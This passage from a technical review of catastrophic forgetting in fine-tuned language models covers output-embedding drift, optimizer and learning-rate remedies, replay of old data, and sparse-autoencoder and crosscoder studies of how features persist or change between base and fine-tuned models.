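Earlier studies had found parts of this pattern. Gu and Feng (2020), in *Investigating Catastrophic Forgetting During Continual Training for Neural Machine Translation*, reduced forgetting by freezing a translation model's output layer, without worsening its translations in the new domain. Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, trained language models from scratch and weakened the pushes on rare tokens. Perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on these tokens fell from 439 to 75, while overall perplexity stayed at 15.5. So the pushes can also harm rare tokens during pretraining.

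### How well token counts predict forgetting

Han and colleagues call a token under-exposed if it is the target fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. Their measure of risk is the share of positions in the old kinds of text whose target is under-exposed. For Pythia-410M, this was 33.9% after a switch to mathematics, 55.9% for code and 63.2% for Korean. Forgetting followed the same order, at 0.043, 0.080 and 0.657 nats. (A rise of one nat means that the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.7, on a geometric average.)

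The jump for Korean is partly due to a higher learning rate. At that same rate, code caused 0.325 nats of forgetting, about half as much as Korean. That is still a large difference for two datasets whose under-exposed shares are only seven points apart, so token counts can't be the only cause. Token counts correctly ranked the three datasets by forgetting within each of three models, but predicted forgetting poorly across models.

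The output layer also matters less when fine-tuning doesn't change the vocabulary much. On Alpaca, a set of English instructions and answers, slowing the training of the output embeddings prevented only 6% to 15% of forgetting in three models. On its Korean counterpart, KoAlpaca, it prevented 30% to 43%.

### A change to one optimizer setting

The proposed remedy is to raise ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ for the output layer only. For a steady gradient g, Adam's step is η × |g| / (|g| + ε). A typical output weight might have a gradient of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which gives 83% of the full step η with the default ε but only 0.05% with the larger one. The output embeddings of frequent tokens have larger gradients, so their steps shrink less, and the method doesn't need a list of rare tokens.

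Han and colleagues tested this in eight settings, with models from 160 million to 12 billion weights, again on Korean and without any old data. In the seven settings where training was stable, it removed 39.4% to 67.9% of forgetting. In Qwen, forgetting fell from 0.629 to 0.202 nats. Average learning of Korean did not fall in the main three-run comparison, but the results for Pythia-410M varied widely. In a separate six-run comparison, the reduction in forgetting ranged from 5% to 47%, and the runs with the smallest reductions also learned less Korean.

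Pythia-160M was the exception. Raising ε removed about 73% of forgetting at a low learning rate, but increased forgetting by 22% at the rate that had made training collapse. It is therefore still necessary to choose a suitable learning rate when raising ε.

Raising ε also helped on benchmarks, though in a different experiment that used mathematics text, a smaller increase in ε and 1% old data. Pythia-6.9B's average accuracy on five tasks fell from 65.9% to 62.7% after ordinary training and to 65.4% with the larger ε. Part of this difference comes from LAMBADA, on which the model trained with the larger ε scored higher than before training. On the other four tasks, accuracy fell by an average of 3.8 points with ordinary training and 1.7 with the larger ε.

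Training the output layer can cause even more forgetting with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and normally leaves the original weights frozen. In Qwen, also training the output layer raised forgetting from 0.121 to 2.820 nats, and the larger ε reduced it to 0.252. These runs used a learning rate ten times that of full fine-tuning, which makes the effect larger.

### Why repair afterwards fails

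If the vectors of absent tokens drift together, moving them back after training should restore the old abilities. Han and colleagues found that the drift was mostly shared. For tokens that never occurred in the Korean text, a single direction accounted for 66% to 81% of the squared movement, compared with 3% to 13% for frequent tokens.

But subtracting part of this shared movement reversed at most 0.7%, 2.5% and 4.6% of the forgetting in three models. Subtracting all of it erased 8% to 134% of the improvement in Korean, where a figure above 100% means the model ended up worse at Korean than before training. In a Qwen model trained with 1% old data, resetting the absent tokens' vectors to their old values increased forgetting by up to 69%.

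The researchers then removed the rest of the movement and kept only the shared part. This multiplied forgetting by 1.6 to 2.4 and hardly affected Korean. They conclude that the removed movement had compensated for the shared drift and protected the old abilities. It isn't clear what would train this compensation, because the absent tokens receive only pushes and the new data contain no deliberate sample of old text. Still, the result shows that the old abilities now depend on how these vectors fit with the rest of the changed network.

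Freezing the output embeddings during training shows that their drift helps cause the damage, either directly or through later changes it sets off elsewhere. The failed repairs after training suggest that by then the damage is no longer confined to those vectors. Moving *every* weight in Qwen halfway back to its pretrained value reversed 81% of the forgetting but lost 30% of the Korean learning. Moving them 5% of the way reversed 11% and lost 1%. These runs also included 1% old data.

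The repairs may also have covered too few tokens. In Qwen, they changed the vectors of the 85,143 tokens, out of 151,936, that never occurred. In another experiment, freezing all tokens with fewer than 100 occurrences, which made up 96.6% of the output embeddings, prevented 68% of forgetting. Many English tokens probably occur a few times in Korean web text, so the repairs would have missed them.

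### Why a correction works for image classes

In the image classifiers, adding one constant to the logits of all absent classes restored much of the lost accuracy. In both cases, training first lowers the logits of whatever is absent, so it is surprising that a correction works in only one of them.

Most of the drift in language models lies in one direction, so less uniform drift doesn't explain the difference. More training doesn't explain it either, at least within the range tested. After 6.7 million tokens, a sixth of the full run, the best repair in Qwen recovered only 1.7% of the forgetting.

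Adam may be part of the reason. The classifier results held with Adam only at small learning rates and weight decay, whereas Han and colleagues chose the learning rates at which their models learned the most Korean. But they did not repeat the repair after training with gradient descent, so the optimizer's effect is unknown.

A more likely reason is that the other layers changed in different ways. Fine-tuning improved the classifiers' features for absent classes because the absent and fine-tuning images shared a style. Training on Korean helps much less with English, and the freezing experiments show that changes in the other layers contribute to forgetting. Among the classifiers, the camera-trap images are a similar case, since a constant could not repair all of the loss. Palit and colleagues restored most of the lost facts in a language model by removing one direction from the change to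 *every* weight matrix. Their fine-tuning data were in English, but the result is consistent with the idea that a repair has to change more than the output layer.

The corrections also differ in that adding a constant raises the logits of absent classes by the same amount for every input, whereas moving an output embedding changes its logit by an amount that depends on the hidden state. A constant would also work less well for language. When an image classifier is tested on absent classes, every correct answer is an absent class, but in the old text used to test Pythia, 37% of the targets were still common in the Korean data. Raising the logits of rare tokens would lower the predicted probability of those targets.

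Results from freezing the whole output layer also hint that the hidden states change. In Pythia-410M trained on KoAlpaca, freezing it increased forgetting by 3.7%, while slowing only the weights with small gradients reduced forgetting by 29.8%. Han and colleagues suggest that a complete freeze also blocks useful compensation by frequent tokens. Another possible explanation is Mai and colleagues' hypothesis that freezing the output layer makes the features change instead. But freezing Qwen's whole output table on Korean text prevented 74% of forgetting.

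A rise in loss alone can't show whether fine-tuning only suppressed the old tokens or damaged the hidden states. Fitting a new output layer to the fine-tuned hidden states, using old text, would help to distinguish the two, but Han and colleagues did not run this test.

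## How much old data is enough to keep a feature

In most of the experiments so far, the features under study never appeared in the fine-tuning data. Replay, which mixes some of the earlier training data into the new data, lets researchers choose how often those features appear. Several studies have tested how much replay a model needs, but they measure loss on old text, benchmark accuracy or translation quality, and not activations. Their results therefore don't show whether fine-tuning suppressed a feature or overwrote it when a score falls. A stable score shows only that the model still uses whatever that score depends on.

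A feature's frequency in the fine-tuning data can be much lower than the replay share, which is the fraction of documents that are old. If 1% of the documents are old, and one old document in a thousand contains the feature, the feature's frequency is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000.

### One percent of old text

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five language models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, on twelve kinds of text. They used 300,000 to 30 million tokens of new text, and pretraining text made up 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 5% of the mix. They measured forgetting as the rise in each model's loss on pretraining text, at the point in fine-tuning where the model best predicted held-out new text.

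They conclude that 1% is enough to prevent most forgetting, with almost no effect on the new task. In one run, the model had seen only about 600,000 old tokens by its best point, after 1,800 steps. One formula fits their results:

rise in loss = E + A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α.

Here D is the number of distinct new tokens, N is the number of weights and p is the replay share. The other letters are constants fitted to each kind of text. Replay has the same effect in this formula as making the network 1 + Bp times larger. For code from GitHub, B is 1,512 and α is 0.61, so 1% replay divides the second term by 16.12^0.61, or about 5.5. The first term, E, is about 0.05 nats whatever the replay share. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the fine-tuning learning rate, which is higher than the rate at the end of pretraining and so undoes some of the benefit of lowering the rate during pretraining.

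The table shows how much of the second term remains, calculated from their constants. The fit has an average error of about 0.5% of the total loss, so the smallest values are rough.

| New text | 0.1% old text | 1% old text | 5% old text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exercises | 18% | 4% | 1% |
| GitHub code | 57% | 18% | 7% |
| Scientific papers | 73% | 25% | 8% |
| Wikipedia | 87% | 49% | 24% |

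Replay helps most when the new text is very unlike the pretraining text, which is also when models forget most.

A small share of old data can be enough because a model minimises its loss by matching the frequencies in its data *given the context*. Suppose 1% of the files in a mix are old, half of the old files use tabs, and all new files use spaces. If a file already has tabs on earlier lines, the best prediction for the next line is a tab, however rare such files are. At the first indented line, there may be nothing to distinguish an old file from a new one, in which case the best probability for a tab is only 0.5%. Even a little replay can therefore preserve the ability to continue a tab-indented file, if it repairs damage as fast as other updates cause it, but the model will still rarely start a file with tabs.

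In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) conclude that, in a simplified one-layer transformer, replay changes the predictions that training converges to, while a penalty on changing important weights mostly changes how fast training converges. In their experiments, the penalty slowed the forgetting of facts but did not prevent it. However, they measured only the model's answers, and in the grammar experiments a pull toward the pretrained weights protected representations without changing the output.

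Replaying old data can also improve performance on the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million weights on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. With the best share of replayed data, the models learned as much as they would have from up to 1.87 times as much new data without replay. The benefit largely disappeared when pretraining had already included most of the new data. Kotha and Liang did not measure retention.

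### Rare features and average loss

The average loss on old text can stay low even if a model loses a rare feature, because few documents contain the feature. At 1,000 tokens per document, 600,000 tokens are 600 documents, which would probably not include a feature that occurs in one document in ten thousand.

Wang and colleagues pretrained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then taught the models facts about 20,000 new people. To test the effect of coverage, they replayed either one biography of each original person or two biographies of half of them. Replay made up the same share of the training data in both cases, but the models forgot noticeably less when it covered all the original people.

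The same problem appears in much longer training. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 35 billion weights on about 12 billion tokens, using legal or German text as the new data. For Nemotron-30B trained on German, 32% replay reduced forgetting from 0.437 to 0.130 nats. This shows that 1% isn't a safe rule for all training runs. It doesn't contradict the 1% result, since they tested no share below 10% and used about 400 times as much text as Bethune and colleagues' largest dataset.

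Thede and colleagues also measured forgetting separately for each category of old text, such as mathematics or web pages. In Nemotron-12B, the categories that had the most forgetting without replay also had the most with it. For each additional nat of forgetting without replay, a category had an additional 0.93 nats of forgetting with 17% replay and 0.78 with 32%.

Their method chooses the replay text during training. It scores each old example by how much its loss has risen since pretraining, and each new example by how far its loss exceeds that of a model trained only on new data. It then trains on the highest-scoring examples from both groups. The replay share starts near zero, because nothing has been forgotten yet, and reaches 19% to 32% by the end of training. In the Nemotron-12B experiment, the method used 24% replay on average and reduced the figure of 0.78 to 0.39. The most vulnerable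 categories appeared up to 2.1 times as often in the replayed text as in the pool of old text. A feature missing from the pool still gets no direct protection.

### Matching the old predictions

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, varied how strongly the old text counts, not how much of it there is. Their training loss is

L = L_new + λ × L_replay,

where each term is an average over its own batch. By default, the replay batch is a quarter the size of the new batch, so a fifth of the sequences are old whatever the value of λ. With λ = 10, the old text has ten times the weight of the new text. In an ordinary mix with 1% replay, it has about a hundredth of the weight. These experiments therefore show how well replay can work, but not the smallest share that is enough.

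In a toy experiment, a transformer with 2 million weights learned four tasks on three-digit numbers, one after another: adding, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. It kept all four with replay, but otherwise lost each task as it learned the next ones.

Marek and colleagues compared two forms of L_replay. One is the usual next-token loss on the old text. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions on the old text have moved from those of the pretrained model:

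KL = Σ π_v log(π_v / p_v),

where π_v and p_v are the old and new probabilities of token v. The gradient with respect to the logit of v is p_v − π_v, so it is zero as long as the predictions haven't changed. The next-token loss, as before, gives p_v − 1 for the token that comes next and p_v for all others.

Suppose the pretrained model gives a tab a probability of 0.7 in some context, and fine-tuning hasn't changed this yet. The KL gradient for the tab is zero. The next-token gradient is −0.3 when the text continues with a tab and 0.7 when it doesn't. If tabs follow 70% of the time, these gradients average to zero, but each one still changes the weights. If the replay text comes from another source, where tabs follow only half the time, the average is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Training on that text then makes tabs less likely, even though fine-tuning hadn't changed their probability.

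The results fit this explanation. A model with 205 million weights, fine-tuned on mathematics, forgot least with the KL penalty and only slightly more with the next-token loss. The difference was larger when Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was fine-tuned to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Llama's pretraining data aren't public, so the replayed text came from another model's training data. The KL penalty prevented almost all of the drop on three benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, while the next-token loss on the same text caused more forgetting than no replay.

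Text from another source can also help, though. Thede and colleagues replayed such text with the next-token loss while training Qwen3.5-9B on German, and 32% replay reduced the average drop on benchmarks from 10.8 to 3.9 points.

### Text written by the model itself

A language model can also generate its own replay text. Marek and colleagues froze a copy of the model before fine-tuning and sampled text from it, using only a start-of-text marker as the prompt. Even the instruction-tuned Llama wrote text like its pretraining data, and its samples included the opening of a medical paper and some Python code. With the KL penalty, generated text worked as well as real or substitute text.

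Generated text protected individual facts less well in the biography experiments. Before learning about the new people, a model with 160 million weights gave the first token of an old fact correctly about 95% of the time. Wang and colleagues then trained it on a mix of text, half of which the model had generated itself. Accuracy on the old facts fell to 21% when they prompted the model for that text with special tokens, and to 56% when they used the pieces of the new biographies that received the most attention inside the model. With 10% generated text, accuracy fell to 13% and 22%, respectively.

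Coverage probably explains much of the difference from the toy network. Any sample of additions helps preserve the rule for adding, but the facts about different people are independent. Wang and colleagues also used the next-token loss, which can train a model on its own mistakes. Generated replay risks losing features that a model rarely uses, because the model rarely writes text containing them.

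### When the network has no room

A network can forget even with strong replay if it lacks the capacity to store both the old and the new information. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model stores about 2 to 4 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 6 million weights could store 1.5 to 3 megabytes.

They pretrained two models of this size on English and Spanish, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with the KL penalty. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and changing λ only moved it along this trade-off. Small or heavily trained models failed to reach a fixed level of Spanish under a strong penalty, and reached it under a weak penalty only with severe forgetting.

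Marek and colleagues inferred spare capacity from model size and pretraining length rather than measuring it directly. Outside the Verilog test, most of their models had at most 46 million weights. In their comparison of model sizes, replay reduced forgetting much more than a larger model did.

### The same share with more training

How much a model forgets depends on the amount of training as well as the replay share. This is clearest for a feature whose share is always zero, where forgetting still varies with the amount of training.

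In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues (2025) fine-tuned multilingual models to translate between English and each of Javanese, Malay and Tagalog. They drew 12,000, 120,000 or 1.2 million sentences per language pair from a single source. They tested the models on directions absent from the data, such as Malay to Tagalog or English to Indonesian.

With 12,000 fine-tuning sentences per language pair, quality changed little in most of the translation directions absent from the data. With 120,000, quality began to fall, especially for translation into Indonesian, and with 1.2 million the forgetting was severe. The absent directions had a frequency of zero in all three cases, so frequency can't explain the difference.

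The number of updates probably explains part of the difference, since one pass through the largest dataset takes a hundred times as many updates as one pass through the smallest. But Liu and Niehues did not control the number of updates, because they stopped training when the validation loss no longer improved, and the larger datasets also contained more to learn. Bethune and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that the number of updates matters, because the loss on old text kept rising within a single run, where the data and the replay share stayed fixed.

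In their formula, β is 0.30 for scientific papers, so ten times as much new text doubles the second term. Since 1% replay divides that term by about four, it lets a model train on roughly 100 times as much new text with the same amount of forgetting.

A small dataset can still do damage if it teaches a rule that conflicts with the old behaviour. Liu and Niehues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with English instructions on 117,000 sentence pairs that linked English with five other languages. The data therefore included translations from German into English, but none from German into Czech. When the model translated between two of the five languages, the share of output in the correct language fell from 85.1% to 22.1%. When they trained the model with instructions in the target language instead, the share was 82.0%, although the data still had no examples of these directions. This shows that the failure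 was avoidable, but not that the model trained with English instructions still had the ability.

### Smaller steps when the loss is high

Without old data or generated text, a developer can still limit how far each update moves the model. Prashant and colleagues propose a learning-rate schedule called FINCH, which makes the updates smaller when the loss on the new data is high.

The reasoning starts from the gradient on a batch. If the predicted probabilities p differ greatly from the target probabilities q, the gradient is large. Its size is at most proportional to the distance between p and q, and this distance is at most √(2L), where L is the batch loss. Each update is η times the gradient, so for small steps the loss on old data can rise by at most

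C × η × √L,

where C is a constant that depends on the network. Setting η = κ/√L makes this limit equal to Cκ at every step. For example, the learning rate is half its base value when the loss is 4, equal to it when the loss is 1, and twice as high when the loss is 0.25. In practice, FINCH uses a moving average of the loss and caps the learning rate.

Prashant and colleagues tested FINCH on two models and three tasks. The table gives the average change on four general benchmarks, in percentage points.

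| Model | New task | Ordinary fine-tuning | FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Facts about invented authors | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Chemistry questions | −10.9 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Instructions in Galician | −14.3 | −2.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Facts about invented authors | −9.0 | −1.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Chemistry questions | −9.6 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Instructions in Galician | −8.5 | −0.5 |

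The changes add up to −61.9 points with ordinary fine-tuning and −3.9 with FINCH, hence the reported figure of 93% less forgetting. With FINCH, the models learned the new tasks about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, or slightly better. On the invented authors task, Qwen scored 83.3% with FINCH, almost the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, whereas a standard schedule with a lower learning rate had reduced its score by about 18 points.

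Some of the drop under ordinary fine-tuning may come from a change in style. Qwen's answers on an instruction-following benchmark shrank from an average of 1,721 characters to 572 after ordinary fine-tuning on the invented authors. A shorter answer can fail a formatting instruction even if the model still represents everything needed to follow it.

The theory only partly explains these results. It assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, which already rescales the updates. The bound also doesn't depend on the direction of the updates, so it can't predict which features they will damage. Over T steps, the bound on the total rise is T × Cκ, which grows as training continues. FINCH can therefore slow the loss of a feature that is absent from the fine-tuning data, but unlike replay, it provides no gradient to restore the feature once it is damaged. Prashant and colleagues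 did not compare the two methods.

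## Following Python and chat features through fine-tuning

Several groups have used sparse autoencoders to follow individual features from a base model into its fine-tuned versions. In some comparisons, only a few percent of the features remain, and in others nearly all do. These results differ partly because researchers differ in how they decide that two features are the same.

### A small model trained on Python and English

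In *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, Horn and Elliott (2024) trained a base model, a one-layer transformer, on about 336 million tokens, half Python code and half English text. They fine-tuned one copy on Lua, another programming language, and a second on simple children's stories. They then merged the two copies by interpolating between their weights, choosing the point where the merged model predicted Lua and stories equally well.

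Neither fine-tuning dataset contains Python, but the Lua code shares some of its features, such as variable assignment and indented blocks. The stories share almost nothing with Python beyond punctuation.

Horn and Elliott trained a separate autoencoder with 16,384 entries on each of the four models. An autoencoder can miss features that its training text lacks, so they trained each one on text from every dataset used to train its model. For the Lua model, for example, they included Python and English as well as Lua.

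### How to match features between two models

Two autoencoders don't have their entries in the same order, so entry 5,506 in one dictionary does not correspond to entry 5,506 in another. Horn and Elliott therefore matched entries by what activates them. They ran the same 3 million tokens through both models and recorded how strongly each entry responded to each token. Two entries match if their responses have a correlation above 80%, a threshold they chose after inspecting matches by hand. A feature of the base model persists if its entry has a match in the fine-tuned model, and disappears if it has none. A feature emerges if its entry in the fine-tuned model has no match in the base model.

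The threshold is strict. If two entries are rarely active, and always equally strongly, their correlation is approximately

r ≈ n_both / √(n_old × n_new),

where n_old and n_new are the numbers of tokens that activate the old and the new entry, and n_both is the number that activate both. Suppose an entry for the sign `=` is active on 100 tokens before fine-tuning. If the new entry is active on the same 100 tokens and 60 others, r is 100 / √(100 × 160) = 0.79, and the feature has officially disappeared. The same happens if the new dictionary divides the feature between two entries with 50 tokens each, since r is then 0.71 for both. "Disappeared" therefore includes features that the model still represents, but more broadly or in pieces.

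*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), a study of features during pretraining, uses a more lenient rule. It pairs entries one to one to maximize total correlation, and accepts a pair at 0.5 or above. Under that rule, the broader `=` entry would persist. In the divided case, one half would persist and the other would count as newly born. Survival rates from studies with different rules are therefore not comparable.

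### Few matches in any of the models

By Horn and Elliott's rule, very little survived.

| Model | Compared with | Matches | Share of dictionary | Entries without a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lua | Base | 571 | 3.5% | About 15,800 |
| Stories | Base | 388 | 2.4% | About 16,000 |
| Merged | Lua and stories | 1,210 | 7.4% | About 15,200 |

The last column is calculated from the dictionary size, assuming that each match involves a different entry. All the dictionaries are the same size, so in the first two rows about as many features disappeared as emerged. Of the merged model's 1,210 matches, 481 involve features from the base model and 729 involve features that emerged in fine-tuning.

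Horn and Elliott report that 959 base features persisted into either fine-tuned model. This is the sum of 571 and 388, so it counts a feature twice if it persisted into both, as at least one did.

That feature responds to variable assignment. The stories hardly ever contain an `=` sign, yet the stories model had a matching entry. Horn and Elliott also used a log-likelihood ratio to score how closely each entry tracks the sign. The score was 7.53 in the base model and 7.64 in the stories model, but only 6.58 in the Lua model, whose data are full of assignments.

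A feature for Python's `except` clauses, which handle errors, disappeared in the Lua model. Lua has no `except` keyword. The closest entry had a correlation of 40.81% with the original and was seven times more active on other tokens. By the formula above, an entry that kept all its old inputs but responded to six times as many tokens would have a correlation of 41%. So the Lua model may still detect `except` clauses, but with a much less specific entry.

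### Were the features of the absent domain the ones lost?

Judging by the totals, absence from the fine-tuning data was probably not the main reason features disappeared. Half of the base model's text was English, and the stories are English too. If only Python features had disappeared, the stories model should have kept far more than 388 features, presumably thousands.

Some evidence suggests that shared features are more likely to survive. The Lua model kept more features than the stories model, and most of the features that lasted from the base model to the merged one concern code. Of those that persisted through the Lua model, 20% track punctuation and 5% track formatting such as indentation and line breaks. But Horn and Elliott did not sort the features that disappeared by domain, so their results don't show whether Python features survived at a higher rate than English ones.

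Some of the apparent loss may also come from the autoencoders. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) reviews evidence that identically trained autoencoders learn different features. A feature with one entry in one autoencoder's dictionary can be split across several entries in another's, and an entry for a specific feature can absorb part of a general one.

A suitable control would train two autoencoders on the same base model from different random starting points and count the matching entries. If only 10% matched, a survival rate of 3.5% would mean a much smaller loss than if 90% did. Horn and Elliott's main results don't include this control, but they say their features correlate less well than those of two similar transformers trained on identical data would.

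### One dictionary for both models

Using one autoencoder for both models avoids differences between their dictionaries. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) applied autoencoders trained on base models to the corresponding chat models in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*. The autoencoders worked well on Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model once the researchers excluded the fewer than 1% of activations that were unusually large. They failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed more than usual during chat training.

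Kutsyk and colleagues (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, examined individual features. They used a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics and a Gemma 2B model fine-tuned first on chat and then on Python. They tested both on the general text used to train the autoencoders, not on text from the fine-tuning tasks.

| Measure | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma 2B, Python |
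|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of activations, before and after | 0.965 | 0.669 |
| Variance explained in the base model | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Variance explained in the fine-tuned model | 0.58 | −10.27 |
| Average correlation of an entry with itself | 0.958 | 0.39 |

In Mistral, most features of general text survived training on mathematics almost unchanged. A few entries stopped activating, but these had barely been active before. The negative value for Gemma means the reconstruction was worse than always guessing the average activation. About 10% of the Gemma entries still had a correlation above 0.8, though Kutsyk and colleagues caution that this could be noise.

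The single dictionary removes one source of false losses, but it can't account for the whole contrast between 0.958 and a survival rate of 3.5%, because Horn and Elliott's models differ from Mistral in size and in how much fine-tuning changed them.

In the discussion below the post, a reader proposed looking for entries that are active in the base model but inactive in the fine-tuned one, as a sign of features that the model can no longer recognise. Kutsyk and colleagues replied that one autoencoder can't establish that the model has lost a feature. Each entry measures the activations along a fixed direction, so it can become inactive because the feature may have moved to another direction, which can also make an old probe fail.

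Their remedy is to train a second autoencoder on the fine-tuned model and match the two dictionaries' entries by their activations, as Horn and Elliott did. This would find a feature that has moved. But a missing match proves that a feature was lost only if the second dictionary contains every feature the model represents, which Kutsyk and colleagues call a strong assumption. A newly fitted probe doesn't need a complete dictionary, but it can test only features someone has chosen in advance, such as the formatting styles that Luo and colleagues tested in Qwen2.5-Coder.

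### Old features on the same tokens in six chat models

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that chat training mostly changes when existing features activate. They compared the base and chat versions of six models with 2 to 9 billion weights, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. For three layers of each base model, they trained an autoencoder with 65,536 entries on web text, allowing 100 entries to be active at a time. They measured the share of the variance it failed to reconstruct.

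In the base model, moving from web text to conversations raised this share by about 5%. Moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%, for a total of 7% to 8%, so the change of text accounted for more of the increase than the fine-tuning did. In the Qwen models the share hardly rose, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the many conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

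Kissane and colleagues had taken such transfer as a sign that base and chat activations are very similar. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through both versions of each model and kept only the tokens whose activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up about 13% to 17% of all tokens, depending on the layer. They then computed two ratios:

- Explained Ratio = (squared error of the autoencoder on the chat activation) / (squared distance between the chat and base activations).
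- Intersection Ratio = (number of entries active in both models) / (number active in at least one).

If the two activations are a squared distance of 10 apart and the autoencoder's squared error is 4, the Explained Ratio is 0.4. A value below 1 means the base dictionary describes the chat activation better than the base activation does. The measured values were between 0.3 and 0.7, so the dictionary still works on tokens where the activations have diverged.

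This result is easier to achieve than it sounds because of how the tokens were selected. If two activations have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the squared distance between them is 0.2 times their squared length. An autoencoder with an error of 0.1 times that squared length would score 0.5 or less on every selected token whose activations have that length. The result also does not rule out new features in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

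The Intersection Ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5, so with 100 active entries in each model, the two versions shared only 18 to 67 of them on the same token. These features fit the definition of repurposed because they are still active, but on different inputs.

It is hard to tell how much of this turnover is meaningful. Only the 100 strongest entries stay active, so a small shift can push an entry off the list. Galichin and colleagues did not compare the ratio with the effect of a random shift of the same size. They also measured the ratio on the tokens that had changed most. The overlap is probably higher on the other 83% to 87%.

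### Similar activations with different sparse features

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* found a similar contrast after much less training. The study fine-tuned a version of Gemma 3 1B that already followed instructions, using at most 2,000 examples per task. For two of the tasks, the table gives the cosine similarity between the model before and after fine-tuning, both for the raw activations and for the entries of the largest autoencoder.

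| Task | Measured on | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | Activations | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 |
| Logical inference | Autoencoder entries | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | Activations | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 |
| Mathematics | Autoencoder entries | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |

Entries that switch on or off near their thresholds can exaggerate the change, as noted earlier. But the raw similarity can hide a real change. Suppose every activation contains the same component of length 5, plus a component of length 1 that depends on the token. If fine-tuning turns the second component by 90 degrees, the activation goes from (5, 1, 0) to (5, 0, 1). The cosine similarity is 25/26, or about 0.96, even though everything specific to the token has changed. An autoencoder subtracts a constant vector first, so it can be more sensitive to the part that varies.

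The study also reports that fine-tuning on data without code disturbed features for code. Its author took the directions in which the activations had moved most, shifted the original activations along them, and listed the entries that switched on or off most often. In layer 22, code was the largest category of entries for both logical inference (4 of 10) and mathematics (5 of 20).

This is weak evidence that features absent from the fine-tuning data degrade most. The lists are short, and the study doesn't give the share of code entries in the whole dictionary. The measurements also used text from the new tasks, and an entry that switches on in a mathematics problem may still respond to code as it did before.

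*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports a narrower change after Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on mathematics, with large shifts in only a small subset of entries. The two findings are compatible because large shifts in a few strong entries are enough to lower the overall similarity.

### New features or repurposed ones

Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning recombines existing features instead of creating new ones. They cite work on reasoning models, which backtrack using a direction that already exists in the base model. Other researchers have found features that seem to exist only in the chat model. Many use a crosscoder, an autoencoder trained on two models at once. Each of its entries has one activation but two directions, one for each model. If the direction for the base model has almost zero length, the entry counts as chat-only.

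*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many entries are wrongly labelled chat-only. The standard training method penalises the length of the directions, so it can shrink a weak base direction to zero even though the base model uses it. The crosscoder can also represent the same concept with one entry in the chat model and a combination of others in the base model.

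To detect such cases, they measured how much of the base model's activations each chat-only entry could still explain. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only entries from the standard crosscoder failed this test. They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the most active entries and doesn't penalise length, and most of its chat-only entries passed. One of these entries is active when a user states something false, and another when a user asks about the model's own experiences.

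These entries also affect the output. Minder and colleagues ranked 3,176 entries of the new crosscoder by how specific they were to the chat model. They added the top half's contribution to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Over nine tokens near the start of each answer, this halved the KL divergence from the chat model's predictions. Adding the bottom half instead reduced it by only 6%.

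About 40% of the chat-only entries are active mainly on the special tokens that separate a user's message from the reply. These tokens rarely or never appear in a base model's pretraining data, which offers a simple explanation for why the features are new.

Crosscoders can also make the opposite error. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), when only a limited number of entries can be active, features shared by both models take up most of them, and the crosscoder seldom selects features specific to a narrow fine-tuning task. Its method adds a loss term for the difference between the models and reserves some entries for that difference.

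Part of the dispute may remain even with better-trained tools. Suppose the chat model represents "the user is mistaken" along the direction 0.71d₁ + 0.71d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are orthogonal directions for false statements and second-person text. An autoencoder trained on the base model reconstructs this perfectly by activating both old entries, which looks like repurposing. A crosscoder can use one active entry instead of two by giving the combination its own entry, which looks like a new feature. Both descriptions fit the same activations. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different inputs. It would help to know whether the base model ever uses the combination as a unit, for instance when it reads a dialogue in which someone is mistaken.

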